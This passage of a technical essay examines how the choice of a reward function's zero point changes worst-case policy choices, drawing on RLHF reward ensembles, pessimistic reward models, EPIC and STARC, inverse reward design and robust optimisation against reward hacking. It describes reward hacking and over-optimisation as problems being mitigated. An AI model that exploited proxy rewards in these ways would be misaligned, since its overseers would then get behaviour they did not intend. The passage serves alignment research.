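|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 72.1 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 75.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 72.7 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 79.2 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 75.9 |
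| Assistant, 3 billion | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 77.9 |

The minimum beat the average single model in every row. This suggests that the constants were at least roughly aligned, because if they were widely scattered, the minimum would follow one model on each prompt and do about as well as a single model. But the minimum lost to the mean in every row except the first, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged it inferior overall.

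Hahami and colleagues attribute the weakness of the minimum to the fact that it ignores every score except the lowest. Leftover differences between the constants could also contribute, because they harm the minimum but not the mean. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because Eisenstein and colleagues report no ensemble trained without the penalty.

Aligning the constants doesn't help when all the reward models share the same error. In one ensemble, every model gave higher scores to lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble's mean score, about half of the assistant's answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data.

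### Constants that look like uncertainty

More recent work often uses the spread between models to decide which responses people should compare next. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates responses from 30 language models and selects two per prompt for labelling. Its reward model has several small networks, or heads, on top of one fixed language model, and each head produces a score. The upper and lower bounds on the reward are the mean of these scores plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

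Unaligned constants can make such a system uncertain about comparisons on which its heads agree. Suppose one head scores three responses 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 6, 5 and 4. Both give the first response an 88% chance of beating the third. But the two scores for each response have a standard deviation of 2. If the system bounds each response's score at one standard deviation either side of the mean, the first response's lead over the third ranges from −2 to 6, and its probability of winning ranges from 12% to 99.8%.

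Melikidze and colleagues prevent this by applying the same squared-sum penalty to each head. They explain that without it, heads can drift apart by arbitrary amounts, which would inflate the spread. Another solution would be to measure the spread across heads of the difference between two responses' scores. Each head's constant cancels in that difference, and in the example this spread is zero.

The system with the penalty matched or outperformed earlier ways of building preference datasets while using as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. This result is for the whole system, so it is only weak evidence of what the penalty contributed.

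Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, come closer to testing it. They compare several ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty and call centring crucial but often overlooked. For ensembles of 20 heads, they tried penalty weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 on each of ten base models. They discarded poorly calibrated settings, then chose the one that best combined confidence with accuracy. The chosen weight was 0.01 for seven base models and 0 for the other three.

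So good results on these measures did not always require centring. However, the three ensembles without it all used a second penalty, which keeps each head close to its random starting point and may also limit drift. Yang and colleagues don't report how the scores changed with the weight alone, and they judged the ensembles by their mean and standard deviation, not by the minimum.

A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could take a trained ensemble, add a separate random constant to each model's scores for each prompt, and measure how much worse the ensemble's minimum score performs. The models' preference predictions would stay the same, so any decline would be due to the constants.

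### Pessimism relative to a reference

Theoretical work on learning from preferences often takes a worst case over every reward function that fits the data reasonably well. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) represents each response as a feature vector and subtracts a fixed reference vector before taking the worst case. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the average reward of a reference distribution over trajectories. Both subtractions remove the constant that comparisons cannot determine.

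For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which equals 1 for every response. This feature cancels in every comparison, so its weight is a free constant, which the analyst limits to within 10 of its estimate. Response A has a second feature that the data covers well, with an estimated score of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Response B has a third feature that the data barely covers, with an estimated score of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 2. If the plausible weights form an ellipsoid, as such analyses usually assume, independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

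| | Estimated score | Total uncertainty | Worst case | Uncertainty relative to reference | Worst case relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10.0 | −9.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.5 | 10.2 | −8.7 | 2 | −0.5 |

The reference is a response that has only the constant feature. When its reward is subtracted, A is the better choice because B's higher estimate rests on little evidence. Without the subtraction, uncertainty about the constant outweighs everything else and the worst case favours B, so pessimism no longer leads the agent to avoid poorly tested responses.

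The choice of reference also affects the result. If B is the reference, B scores exactly 0. A scores −0.5 with an uncertainty of about 2, so its worst case is about −2.5 and the rule picks B.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply the idea to a neural reward model. They train it to predict the recorded preferences while giving the lowest possible score to the policy that currently does best under it. The score is that policy's lead over a reference policy, usually one trained to imitate the responses in the data. With an absolute score, training could push it towards minus infinity by subtracting a constant from every reward, without changing the predicted preferences. The lead avoids this because both policies answer the same prompts, so C(x) cancels for every prompt.

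On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. This comparison tests pessimism as a whole, including the choice of reference.

Methods without a separate reward model can also use a reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the preferences. The trained policy π implies the reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt, where π_ref is the starting policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several such policies on separate parts of the data. They subtract from each implied reward its average over responses to the same prompt in the rest of the data, then take the minimum.

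This gives the average response in the data a reward of about zero under every policy in the ensemble. For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method doesn't overestimate how much better any response is than that average. The guarantee doesn't cover a response's absolute reward, because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

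The large experiments use a faster version that takes the minimum of the policies' probabilities for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and rescales these minimums to add up to 1. In tests on two language models, it beat the starting policy on 76.1% and 87.2% of prompts, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival methods. This version doesn't subtract the average, so these results don't show whether doing so helps.

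The implied reward r has a fixed zero here even without the subtraction. Because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, the average of e^(r/β) over responses from π_ref must equal 1. When β is small, the best response that π_ref can produce therefore has an implied reward close to zero. The minimum over whole responses would then be close to minimax regret, which also gives the best option under each hypothesis a value of zero.

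A penalty on unusual responses can also include a reference. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise a response by how far its internal representation in the reward model lies from those of the starting policy's responses. They prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. Adding C(x) to the scores leaves this distance unchanged, so the penalty does not depend on where the reward model's zero is set.

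## Ways of fixing a common zero, and the policies they lead to

An agent can use maximin without depending on how each reward function was written, but only if it follows a fixed rule for setting each function's zero. Minimax regret uses one such rule, which assigns a value of zero to the best policy under each reward function. Other rules set the zero elsewhere, and switching rules can change the chosen policy as much as shaping did.

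### Five zeros for one problem

Suppose a recipe replaces R_i with a reward that differs from it only by potential shaping. The returns under the replacement are J_i(π) − z_i, where z_i is the zero that the recipe sets for hypothesis i. For the recipe to work, z_i must shift by the same amount as the returns when R_i is shaped. For example, if shaping lowers all of R_i's returns by 3, z_i must also fall by 3.

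The worst return, the average return, the best return and the return of any fixed policy all meet this condition. So does an arbitrary choice such as the best return plus 5 under R_1 and the best return under R_2. Independence from shaping therefore rules out very little. The table applies five zeros to the earlier example, where the returns under R_1 and R_2 are 10 and 0 for A, 6 and 6 for B, and 0 and 8 for C.

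| What gets a value of zero | Zero under R_1 | Zero under R_2 | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst policy under each hypothesis | 0 | 0 | B |
| The average of the three policies | 5.33 | 4.67 | A with probability 1/15, otherwise B |
| The best policy under each hypothesis | 10 | 8 | A with probability 1/5, otherwise B |
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | A |
| Policy C | 0 | 8 | C |

An agent that cannot randomise picks B in the first three rows, because it switches to A only when the zero of R_1 is more than 6 above the zero of R_2. Even this agent's choice differs in the last two rows.

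The second row amounts to using a reference policy that chooses among A, B and C at random, so its result depends on how someone lists the options. Listing A twice changes the averages to 6.5 and 3.5 and raises the probability of choosing A from 1/15 to 3/10.

A reference policy acts as a default. The agent leaves it only for a policy that is better under every hypothesis, by the earlier Pareto result.

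### Canonical forms built to measure distance

Researchers who test reward-learning methods also want a canonical form, because they need to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. Comparing the two number by number would make a shaped copy look very different from the original. Gleave and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of alternatives. Both methods put each reward into a canonical form, rescale it, and measure the distance between the results.

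EPIC's canonical form replaces R(s,a,s') by

R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ],

where S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. The first two terms in the bracket are potential shaping, with the average reward for a random move out of each state as the potential. The last term subtracts a constant γm at every step, where m is the average reward over all random moves. Together they lower every return by

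E[R(s_0,A,S')] + γm + γ²m + γ³m + …

EPIC's zero is the return of an imaginary agent that acts at random in a world where every action leads to a random state. Such a policy usually can't exist in the real environment.

The simplest STARC recipe takes a real policy π, uses V^π(s), its return from state s, as the potential, and averages the reward over each action's possible next states. The return of π is then zero from every state, not only the starting state, so earlier shaping of the rewards doesn't affect an agent's choices even if it replans partway through.

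These two zeros can lead to different choices. In the two-room house, the kitchen earns 1 per step under R_1 and 0.1 under R_2, the study earns 0.5 and 0.3, and γ is 0.9. A step ending in the hallway would earn 0, though no step ever ends there. If all three states are given equal probability, EPIC's zeros are 5 for R_1 and 1.33 for R_2. If the STARC reference policy chooses each room with probability 1/2, STARC's zeros are 7.5 and 2.

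| Zero | Returns of the kitchen | Returns of the study | Maximin choice without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 10, 1 | 5, 3 | Study |
| EPIC | 5, −0.33 | 0, 1.67 | Study |
| STARC, random reference policy | 2.5, −1 | −2.5, 1 | Kitchen |

EPIC's zero also depends on rewards that the robot can never collect. If R_1 gave 1.5 for arriving in the hallway, its EPIC zero would be 10 and the robot would choose the kitchen, even though this would not change any policy's return. Skalse and colleagues note that EPIC standardises shaping but not redistribution, because Gleave and colleagues designed it to work without knowledge of the environment.

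Neither group set out to compare values under different hypotheses. To define a distance, a canonical form only has to map equivalent rewards to the same reward function, and it hardly matters which one. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances agree up to constant factors, whichever canonical form they use, and that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret relative to the range of returns. They tested this on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. With the same method of rescaling and measuring, the distance based on a random reference policy had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Regret is a difference between two returns under one reward function, so this test can't show that one zero is better than another.

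STARC's conditions even exclude the zero that minimax regret uses. They require the canonical form of a sum of two rewards to be the sum of their canonical forms. A fixed policy's return adds up in this way, but the best return doesn't. In the A, B, C example, the best returns under R_1 and R_2 are 10 and 8, which sum to 18, while the best return under R_1 + R_2 is B's 12. Every STARC form therefore puts its zero at a weighted combination of policies' returns, where the weights add up to 1 and some may be negative. For example, a second STARC recipe picks the equivalent reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares. In a one-step choice among A, B and C, this subtracts a weighted average of the three returns. Equal weights give the second row of the first table, and other weights lead to other policies.

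In large environments the agent would also have to estimate its zero. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, when the true distance is 0. They attribute the error to noise. Their estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, and the noise did not harm the ranking of rewards by distance. A maximin agent would be more sensitive to such errors, because any error in the estimated return of its reference policy acts as an offset.

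### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a common zero for planning. In inverse reward design, a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind. Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which the robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the cells are lava, which the designer never considered. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't tell whether lava is good or bad. It samples reward functions that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them.

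Each reward function in the sample is a weighted sum of features, such as indicators for the type of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to the features everywhere in the training map does not change the robot's beliefs about the weights. But it would change a worst-case plan, because the shift adds a different constant to the reward under each set of weights. The robot's evidence therefore does not determine the common zero that worst-case planning needs.

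Their argument for a reference point uses a choice between two actions. Subtract the second action's features from both. The second action now has a reward of 0 under every set of weights, so the robot picks it unless the first action is better under all of them. Suppose the first action is better by 5 under one set of weights and worse by 1 under another. Measured from the second action, its worst value is −1, and the robot picks the second. If we subtract the first action's features instead, the second action has a worst value of −5, and the robot picks the first. They conclude that rewards "are not absolute, they are relative", and they tried three baselines:

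- **The initial state.** Every reward function gives the starting position a value of zero. When the robot is very unsure about everything else, it stays where it is or tries to.
- **Training feature counts.** The zero is the average of the features that the robot would meet if it optimised the designer's reward in the training map. An unsure robot then tries to reproduce that behaviour.
- **The log normaliser.** The robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^(return) over all possible trajectories. What remains is the log probability of a trajectory under a model in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely.

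The third baseline is close to minimax regret when the best trajectory is much better than the rest, because its term makes up most of the sum. If A, B and C are the only trajectories, the zeros are 10.02 and 8.13, and the maximin agent picks A with probability 0.19 instead of 0.2. The baseline differs more from minimax regret when there are many good trajectories, since each one raises the sum.

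Before their main experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the baselines under two ways of taking the worst case, over whole trajectories and separately at each step. Training feature counts did best. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like those from training. They expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

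The choice between trajectories and steps made a bigger difference. Taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust, which seems to weaken the earlier argument against per-step minima. They attribute the result to the robot's limited sample of reward functions. With a separate minimum at each step, one function in the sample can give lava a low reward, another can give grass a low reward, and so on. With a single minimum for the whole trajectory, one function has to give all of them low rewards. The rewards in Lavaland also depend on terrain, which leaves room for a constant per step, removable by subtracting a baseline from each step, but hardly any room for the varying potentials that trapped the robot in the hallway.

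With the chosen planner, the robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the designer's reward literally, even when it had no feature that identified lava. But the experiments measured how often the robot entered lava, and a robot that treats anything new as dangerous will do well on that measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The results support the training baseline for a robot in familiar surroundings where the main danger is something unfamiliar. I don't expect them to carry over to tasks where the familiar behaviour is dangerous.

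Some later work omits the reference point. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) scores each state directly by its lowest sampled reward, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance.

### Measuring against a demonstrator

When the agent learns from demonstrations, the demonstrator's own policy π_E is an obvious reference. In 2007, Syed and Schapire described learning from a demonstrator as a game. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses the weights. The learner's payoff is its return minus the demonstrator's, so it solves

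max over π of min over i of [J_i(π) − J_i(π_E)].

Subtracting the demonstrator's return from the learner's cancels any offsets, as it does in regret. The learner can always guarantee a score of 0 by copying the demonstrator. It can guarantee more only if some policy beats the demonstrator under every candidate reward. If the true reward is among the candidates and the demonstrator is optimal under it, no such policy exists, so copying is an optimal worst-case choice.

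The game is therefore most useful when the demonstrator is mediocre. Suppose the demonstrator in the A, B, C example earns 3 under R_1 and 4 under R_2. Subtracting these leaves returns of 7 and −4 for A, 3 and 2 for B, and −3 and 4 for C. The best policy picks C with probability 1/8 and otherwise B, and it beats the demonstrator by 2.25 under both hypotheses. If the demonstrator had done A, the agent would have chosen A too.

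Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, put the two kinds of zero side by side. Their method, BROIL, draws a sample of reward functions from a probability distribution and scores a policy by

λ × (its average result) + (1 − λ) × (its average result in the worst tail).

The second term is the conditional value at risk, which depends on offsets. In the absolute version, a policy's result under a sampled reward is its return. The baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward and not, despite the name, the return of the best available policy. Offsets don't change how expected value ranks policies, so the two versions agree when λ is 1. If they disagree at a lower λ with the same sample, the difference comes from the choice of zero.

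The absolute and baseline-regret versions disagreed in a small grid with white and red cells of unknown cost. A single demonstration went through white cells to an exit. It suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much, and it didn't cover a corner of the grid from which the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions that fitted the demonstration and used the worst 5% as the tail. With λ at 0, the absolute version took a shortcut through a red cell, while the baseline-regret version avoided red altogether. The baseline-regret version took shortcuts only as λ increased.

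The worst cases for the absolute version are rewards under which every cell has a strongly negative reward, so its policy leaves quickly. The demonstrator would also have had a low return under those rewards, and subtracting that return removes much of the penalty. The remaining risk comes from red, which the demonstrator never touched. The absolute version also has a common zero, because the rewards depend only on colour and the task ends at the exit, which makes having left worth 0 under every candidate.

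Each version did well by its own standard. The absolute policy's returns varied less across the sampled rewards, while the baseline-regret policy's worst outcomes were better when measured against the demonstrator. Both outperformed a later linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's approach, which also avoided red but tried to match the demonstrator's features so closely that it acted largely at random and did not always finish quickly. The experiment can't establish which zero is right, because Brown and colleagues deliberately did not commit to a true reward.

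Without a demonstrator, only the absolute version is available. Brown and colleagues used it to decide when to replace parts in an ageing machine, a problem in which costs have a natural zero. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced anything, because the expected cost of waiting was low, while the policy for λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes earlier.

The natural zero is harder to find in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, where Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extend BROIL to continuous movements and unknown environments. They derive both the absolute and baseline-regret versions but use the absolute one for simplicity. In one test, a simulated robot was given three comparisons between demonstrations, from which it had to learn to collect rubbish in a white area and keep out of the grey area around it. Its reward functions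 assigned weights to being in the white area, being in the grey area, and picking up rubbish. If the robot is always in one area or the other, adding the same number to the first two weights raises the return of every 100-step run equally. That number can't be determined from comparisons between runs of equal length, but it can influence which rewards end up in the tail. The robot still collected 8.4 pieces per run, compared with 3.4 for the best rival method. Javed and colleagues report no results for the baseline-regret version on this task, so we don't know whether the zero made a difference.

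### Giving every candidate the same mean

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build the common zero into the set of candidates. Their agent has a reference policy and a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent maximises its worst-case return over all rewards that have this correlation and have mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy.

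They multiply returns by 1 − γ, so a policy's return is its average reward per step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. The reference policy then has a return of exactly M under every candidate. For any other policy π, let L be the ratio of how often π and the reference policy visit each state and action. The return of π is

M + E[(L − 1)(R − M)],

where the average is over the reference policy's visits. Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every candidate then has the form

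R = M + V[ rP + √(1 − r²) U ],

where U can be any function that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Write g for the policy's average of P, and χ² for the average of (L − 1)², which measures how far the policy departs from the reference. The proxy accounts for g² of this departure. The worst U points directly against the rest, which gives a worst-case return of

M + V[ rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²) ].

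The agent gains from doing well on the proxy and pays for departures from the reference policy that the proxy doesn't explain.

Liu and colleagues observe that M and V don't affect which policy is best, and they set M to 0 and V to 1 without loss of generality. For M, this is true only because every candidate has the same M. In the earlier example, the reference policy A returns 10 under R_1 and 0 under R_2, and maximin picks B. Giving A the same value under both hypotheses sets a common zero and changes the choice to A, whatever the shared value is.

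A shared zero at the reference policy suits the purpose here. Liu and colleagues count it as reward hacking when an agent trained on a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy, and their worst-case score is a lower bound on the improvement over that policy.

Shaping can still affect the worst-case choice through the correlation, which compares rewards step by step. In the earlier example, shaping changed the cleaning robot's reward for the first step to 3.5 in the kitchen or −1.5 in the study, and for every later step to 0.5 in both rooms. The shaped and original rewards are behaviourally equivalent. But if the original reward is the proxy and the reference policy picks a room by tossing a coin, their correlation is only 0.31, and larger potentials can bring it as close to zero as we like.

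With r set to 0.9, this changes what the robot does. If the proxy is the original reward, going to the kitchen has a worst-case gain of 0.9 over the reference policy, so the robot goes there. If the proxy is the shaped reward, the worst-case gain is −0.13, so the robot keeps tossing a coin. Fixing the mean doesn't help, because shaping has changed which rewards count as candidates. EPIC avoids this particular problem by putting both rewards into canonical form before computing their correlation, and the same step would restore the correlation to 1 here.

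Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks and a language-model task. The main alternative, ORPO, optimises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The reference policy scores 0 on every measure in the table.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
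| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min had the better worst case on all five tasks, but ORPO earned more true reward on three. A more thoroughly trained version of ORPO did even better in the worst case on the tomato task, at −1.1. The worst-case figures leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the candidate rewards can be arbitrarily bad.

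Every max-min figure in the last column is negative. The reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0, so by the method's own criterion, keeping it would have been better than training. Training evidently did not find the best policy for its objective, and the guarantee does not cover the gains in true reward shown in the table. A variant that restricts the candidates to weighted sums of known features reached positive worst cases over that smaller set, 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the test included features of the true reward outside the known set.

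The results also depend heavily on r, which nobody knows in practice. On the tomato task, the reference policy earned a true reward of 5.96 before rescaling. The max-min policy earned between 6.65 and 8.24 when r was between 0.2 and 0.6, and about 1 or less at every other value tested. Liu and colleagues chose r for each task by looking for the best worst-case return. For future work, they suggest minimising the largest regret across values of r. This would add a second zero to the method, because regret at each r is measured from the best worst-case return achievable for that r.

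## What a shared zero would mean: comparing levels of value across hypotheses

To find a policy's worst return, an agent must compare the policy's returns under different hypotheses. In the A, B, C example, it must judge that A's return of 0 under R_2 is worse than A's return of 10 under R_1. This judgement assumes level comparability, meaning that a value under one hypothesis can meaningfully be called "as good as" a value under another. Minimax regret assumes less because it compares losses. Judging that a loss of 8 under R_2 is worse than a loss of 4 under R_1 depends on the scales of the two reward functions but not on their zeros.

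A canonical form gives the agent numbers to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that equal numbers mean equally good results. Economists faced the same problem when they asked what it means for one person to be better off than another.

### Comparing persons

Kenneth Arrow asked how a planner could rank social states, such as different tax systems, using only individuals' preferences. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to let the planner use a numerical utility u(x,i) for each social state x and person i. The planner then has to know which features of these numbers are meaningful. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) expresses the possible answers as invariance axioms, each of which requires the planner's ranking to stay the same under a particular kind of change to the utilities.

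| What the planner can compare between persons | Changes that must not affect the ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | u(x,i) becomes φ_i(u(x,i)), with a separate increasing function φ_i for each person |
| Gains and losses | u(x,i) becomes α_i + βu(x,i), with a separate constant for each person and a shared positive β |
| Levels | u(x,i) becomes φ(u(x,i)), with the same increasing function for everyone |
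| Levels, gains and losses | u(x,i) becomes α + βu(x,i), with a shared constant and a shared positive β |

Potential shaping makes the change in the second row, with β equal to 1 and α_i equal to −c_i.

This change doesn't affect how options rank by total utility, just as shaping doesn't affect how policies rank by expected return, but it can change how options rank by the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose option x gives Ann 2 and Bob 9, and option y gives Ann 4 and Bob 5. The worst-off person does better under y. If we add 10 to Ann's utility under both options, x gives 12 and 9 while y gives 14 and 5, so the worst-off person now does better under x. The total is higher under x both before and after the addition.

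D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that summing utilities is the only rule that fits the second row and meets three further conditions. The ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two, an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher, and it must not matter who has which utility. Their theorem adapts Milnor's theorem about insufficient reason, replacing unknown states of nature with persons.

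If the planner can compare levels instead, as in the third row, the same three conditions and two mild additions lead to leximin, which ranks options by how well off their worst-off person is, then by the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Summing also satisfies the two additions, so the rules differ only in which comparisons between people they rely on.

A planner who can compare only levels cannot weigh one person's loss against another's. A planner using leximin therefore puts the worst-off person first, no matter how small that person's gain or how large everyone else's losses.

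A shared zero is of little use to maximin without a shared scale. D'Aspremont and Gevers also consider utilities that share a constant but have separate scales, so that u(x,i) may become α + β_i u(x,i). They show that this is equivalent to having separate constants too. For example, we can double R_2's returns, add 10 to the returns under both hypotheses, halve R_2's returns, and then subtract 5 from both. Each step is allowed, but together they raise R_1's returns by 5 and leave R_2's unchanged.

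### Hypotheses in place of persons

These results carry over if we replace persons with hypotheses and social states with policies. One of the additional conditions for leximin requires the planner to ignore anyone who is indifferent between all the options, and maximin can violate it. Suppose we add a hypothesis R_3 to the A, B, C example, under which every policy earns −50. All three policies now have a worst return of −50, so maximin ranks them equally, even though R_3 gives no reason to change the ranking. If every policy earned 100 under R_3, maximin would still pick B. Leximin picks B in both cases, but it is as sensitive as maximin to the offset of R_1 and picks A when Φ_1 = 10.

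The analogy is weaker when it comes to reasons for favouring the worst case. Everyone in a society exists, and someone whose life is going badly has a claim to help, but at most one reward hypothesis is right, and nobody experiences a low return under a false one. The agent may still want to guard against low returns out of caution, but minimising regret is also cautious.

Equal treatment is also harder to justify for hypotheses than for people. It is unfair to count one person's welfare for less than another's, but not to give less weight to an implausible hypothesis. An agent could justify treating its hypotheses alike at most on the grounds that it doesn't know which is more likely.

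There is also less evidence for comparing levels across reward hypotheses than across people. To judge whether Ann is worse off than Bob, we can look at their health, income and mood. R_1 and R_2 usually describe the same person in the same circumstances, and differ only in the preferences they assign to that person.

The analogy is closest when each reward function represents a real group of people, such as when a developer trains a separate reward model for each group of users. Deciding where to put the zeros then means answering the familiar question of which group is worse off.

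### Outcomes with the same value in every state

Decision theorists who defend worst-case rules usually assume a shared zero in their models. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this preference.

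Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this with maxmin expected utility, which values an act f at

min over P in C of E_P[u(f(s))],

where C is a set of probability distributions and f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s. If the chance of black in the second urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility is proportional to money, a bet on either colour there is worth only $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. If C contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes maximin.

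The utility function u is the same in every state, so a prize of $100 is equally good whether the ball is black or red. The model therefore already has a common zero. Constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, also have the same utility in every state.

These acts are central to Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom. Mixing two acts with the same constant act, for example by tossing a coin, must not change which of the two is better. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler drop this stronger requirement because a third act whose value varies between states can hedge against one of the other acts by doing well where it does badly.

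We can see the difference by treating R_1 and R_2 as the states. Mixing A and B each evenly with a constant act worth −10 in both states gives returns of 0 and −5 for A and −2 and −2 for B, so maximin still prefers B. Mixing them instead with an act worth −10 under R_1 and 0 under R_2 gives returns of 0 and 0 for A and −2 and 3 for B, so maximin now prefers A. Shaping R_1 with Φ_1 = 10 produced twice these last returns.

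If the second mixture involves a real loss, switching to A makes sense, because A does best in the state where the loss occurs. But shaping changes only how the reward function is written. Defending the switch after shaping would require showing that the new zero describes the person's situation better than the old one.

A constant act is hard to define when the states are reward hypotheses. A robot that cleans the kitchen produces the same physical result under each hypothesis, but in the two-room house that result was worth 10 under R_1 and 1 under R_2. The agent needs an outcome with the same value under every hypothesis, and it can't recognise one until it knows how to compare levels.

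### When value depends on the state

Economists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of an outcome varies with the state. Health insurance is a common example, because money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill. Let u_s be the utility function in state s and p_s the probability of that state. The expected utility of an act f is the sum over states of

p_s u_s(f(s)).

Adding a separate constant to each u_s never changes the person's choice, just as offsets never change an expected-value choice. Someone's choice of insurance can show how much money they would give up when healthy to have more when ill, but not whether they think illness is worse than health.

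The usual solution is to assume that a constant act has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls this a convention that "lacks choice-theoretic meaning", since no pattern of choices could refute it. *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) also objects to Savage's assumption that every consequence is available as a constant act, because some consequences make sense only in certain states. For example, nobody can enjoy a sunny picnic in a state where it rains all day.

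Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, rebuilds the maxmin rule without constant acts. Hill assigns the best consequence in each state the same utility across states, and does the same for the worst. Mixtures of the two serve as "essentially constant acts", which have the same utility in every state even though their consequences differ. Hill's axioms can be tested because they require people to treat these mixtures as safe options when they hedge.

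This approach would set the scale of each hypothesis as well as its zero. The returns of A, B and C span 10 units under R_1 and 8 under R_2, so the best and worst returns can both match only if we scale R_2 up by a quarter. If the scales stay fixed, we can align only the best returns or only the worst. Aligning the best returns gives the minimax regret choice, and aligning the worst leaves B as the maximin choice.

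The best essentially constant act would also give the result of A if R_1 is right and the result of C if R_2 is right. No single policy does this unless the agent first learns which hypothesis is right. People could imagine such acts and compare them, but the agent can't offer them as ordinary choices.

Other approaches to state-dependent utility do not fix the levels. Hill notes that several of them determine utility only up to a "cardinal unit comparable transformation", which allows a separate constant in each state but keeps the scale common. Potential shaping allows the same changes.

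One way to learn more is to observe people who can influence which state occurs. Someone who pays to reduce their risk of illness, rather than just to be compensated for it, shows that they consider illness worse. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) reports that researchers think the problem can be solved only when people have this kind of influence, but he disagrees. In separate work on bets and beliefs, he argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences between hypothetical situations.

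An agent unsure of its reward function has little access to the first kind of evidence, because its actions don't normally determine which hypothesis is right. A person deciding whether to cultivate a new taste comes closer to having it, but they decide with their present tastes, which may give a poor idea of how good life would be with the new one.

### Gains from a disagreement point

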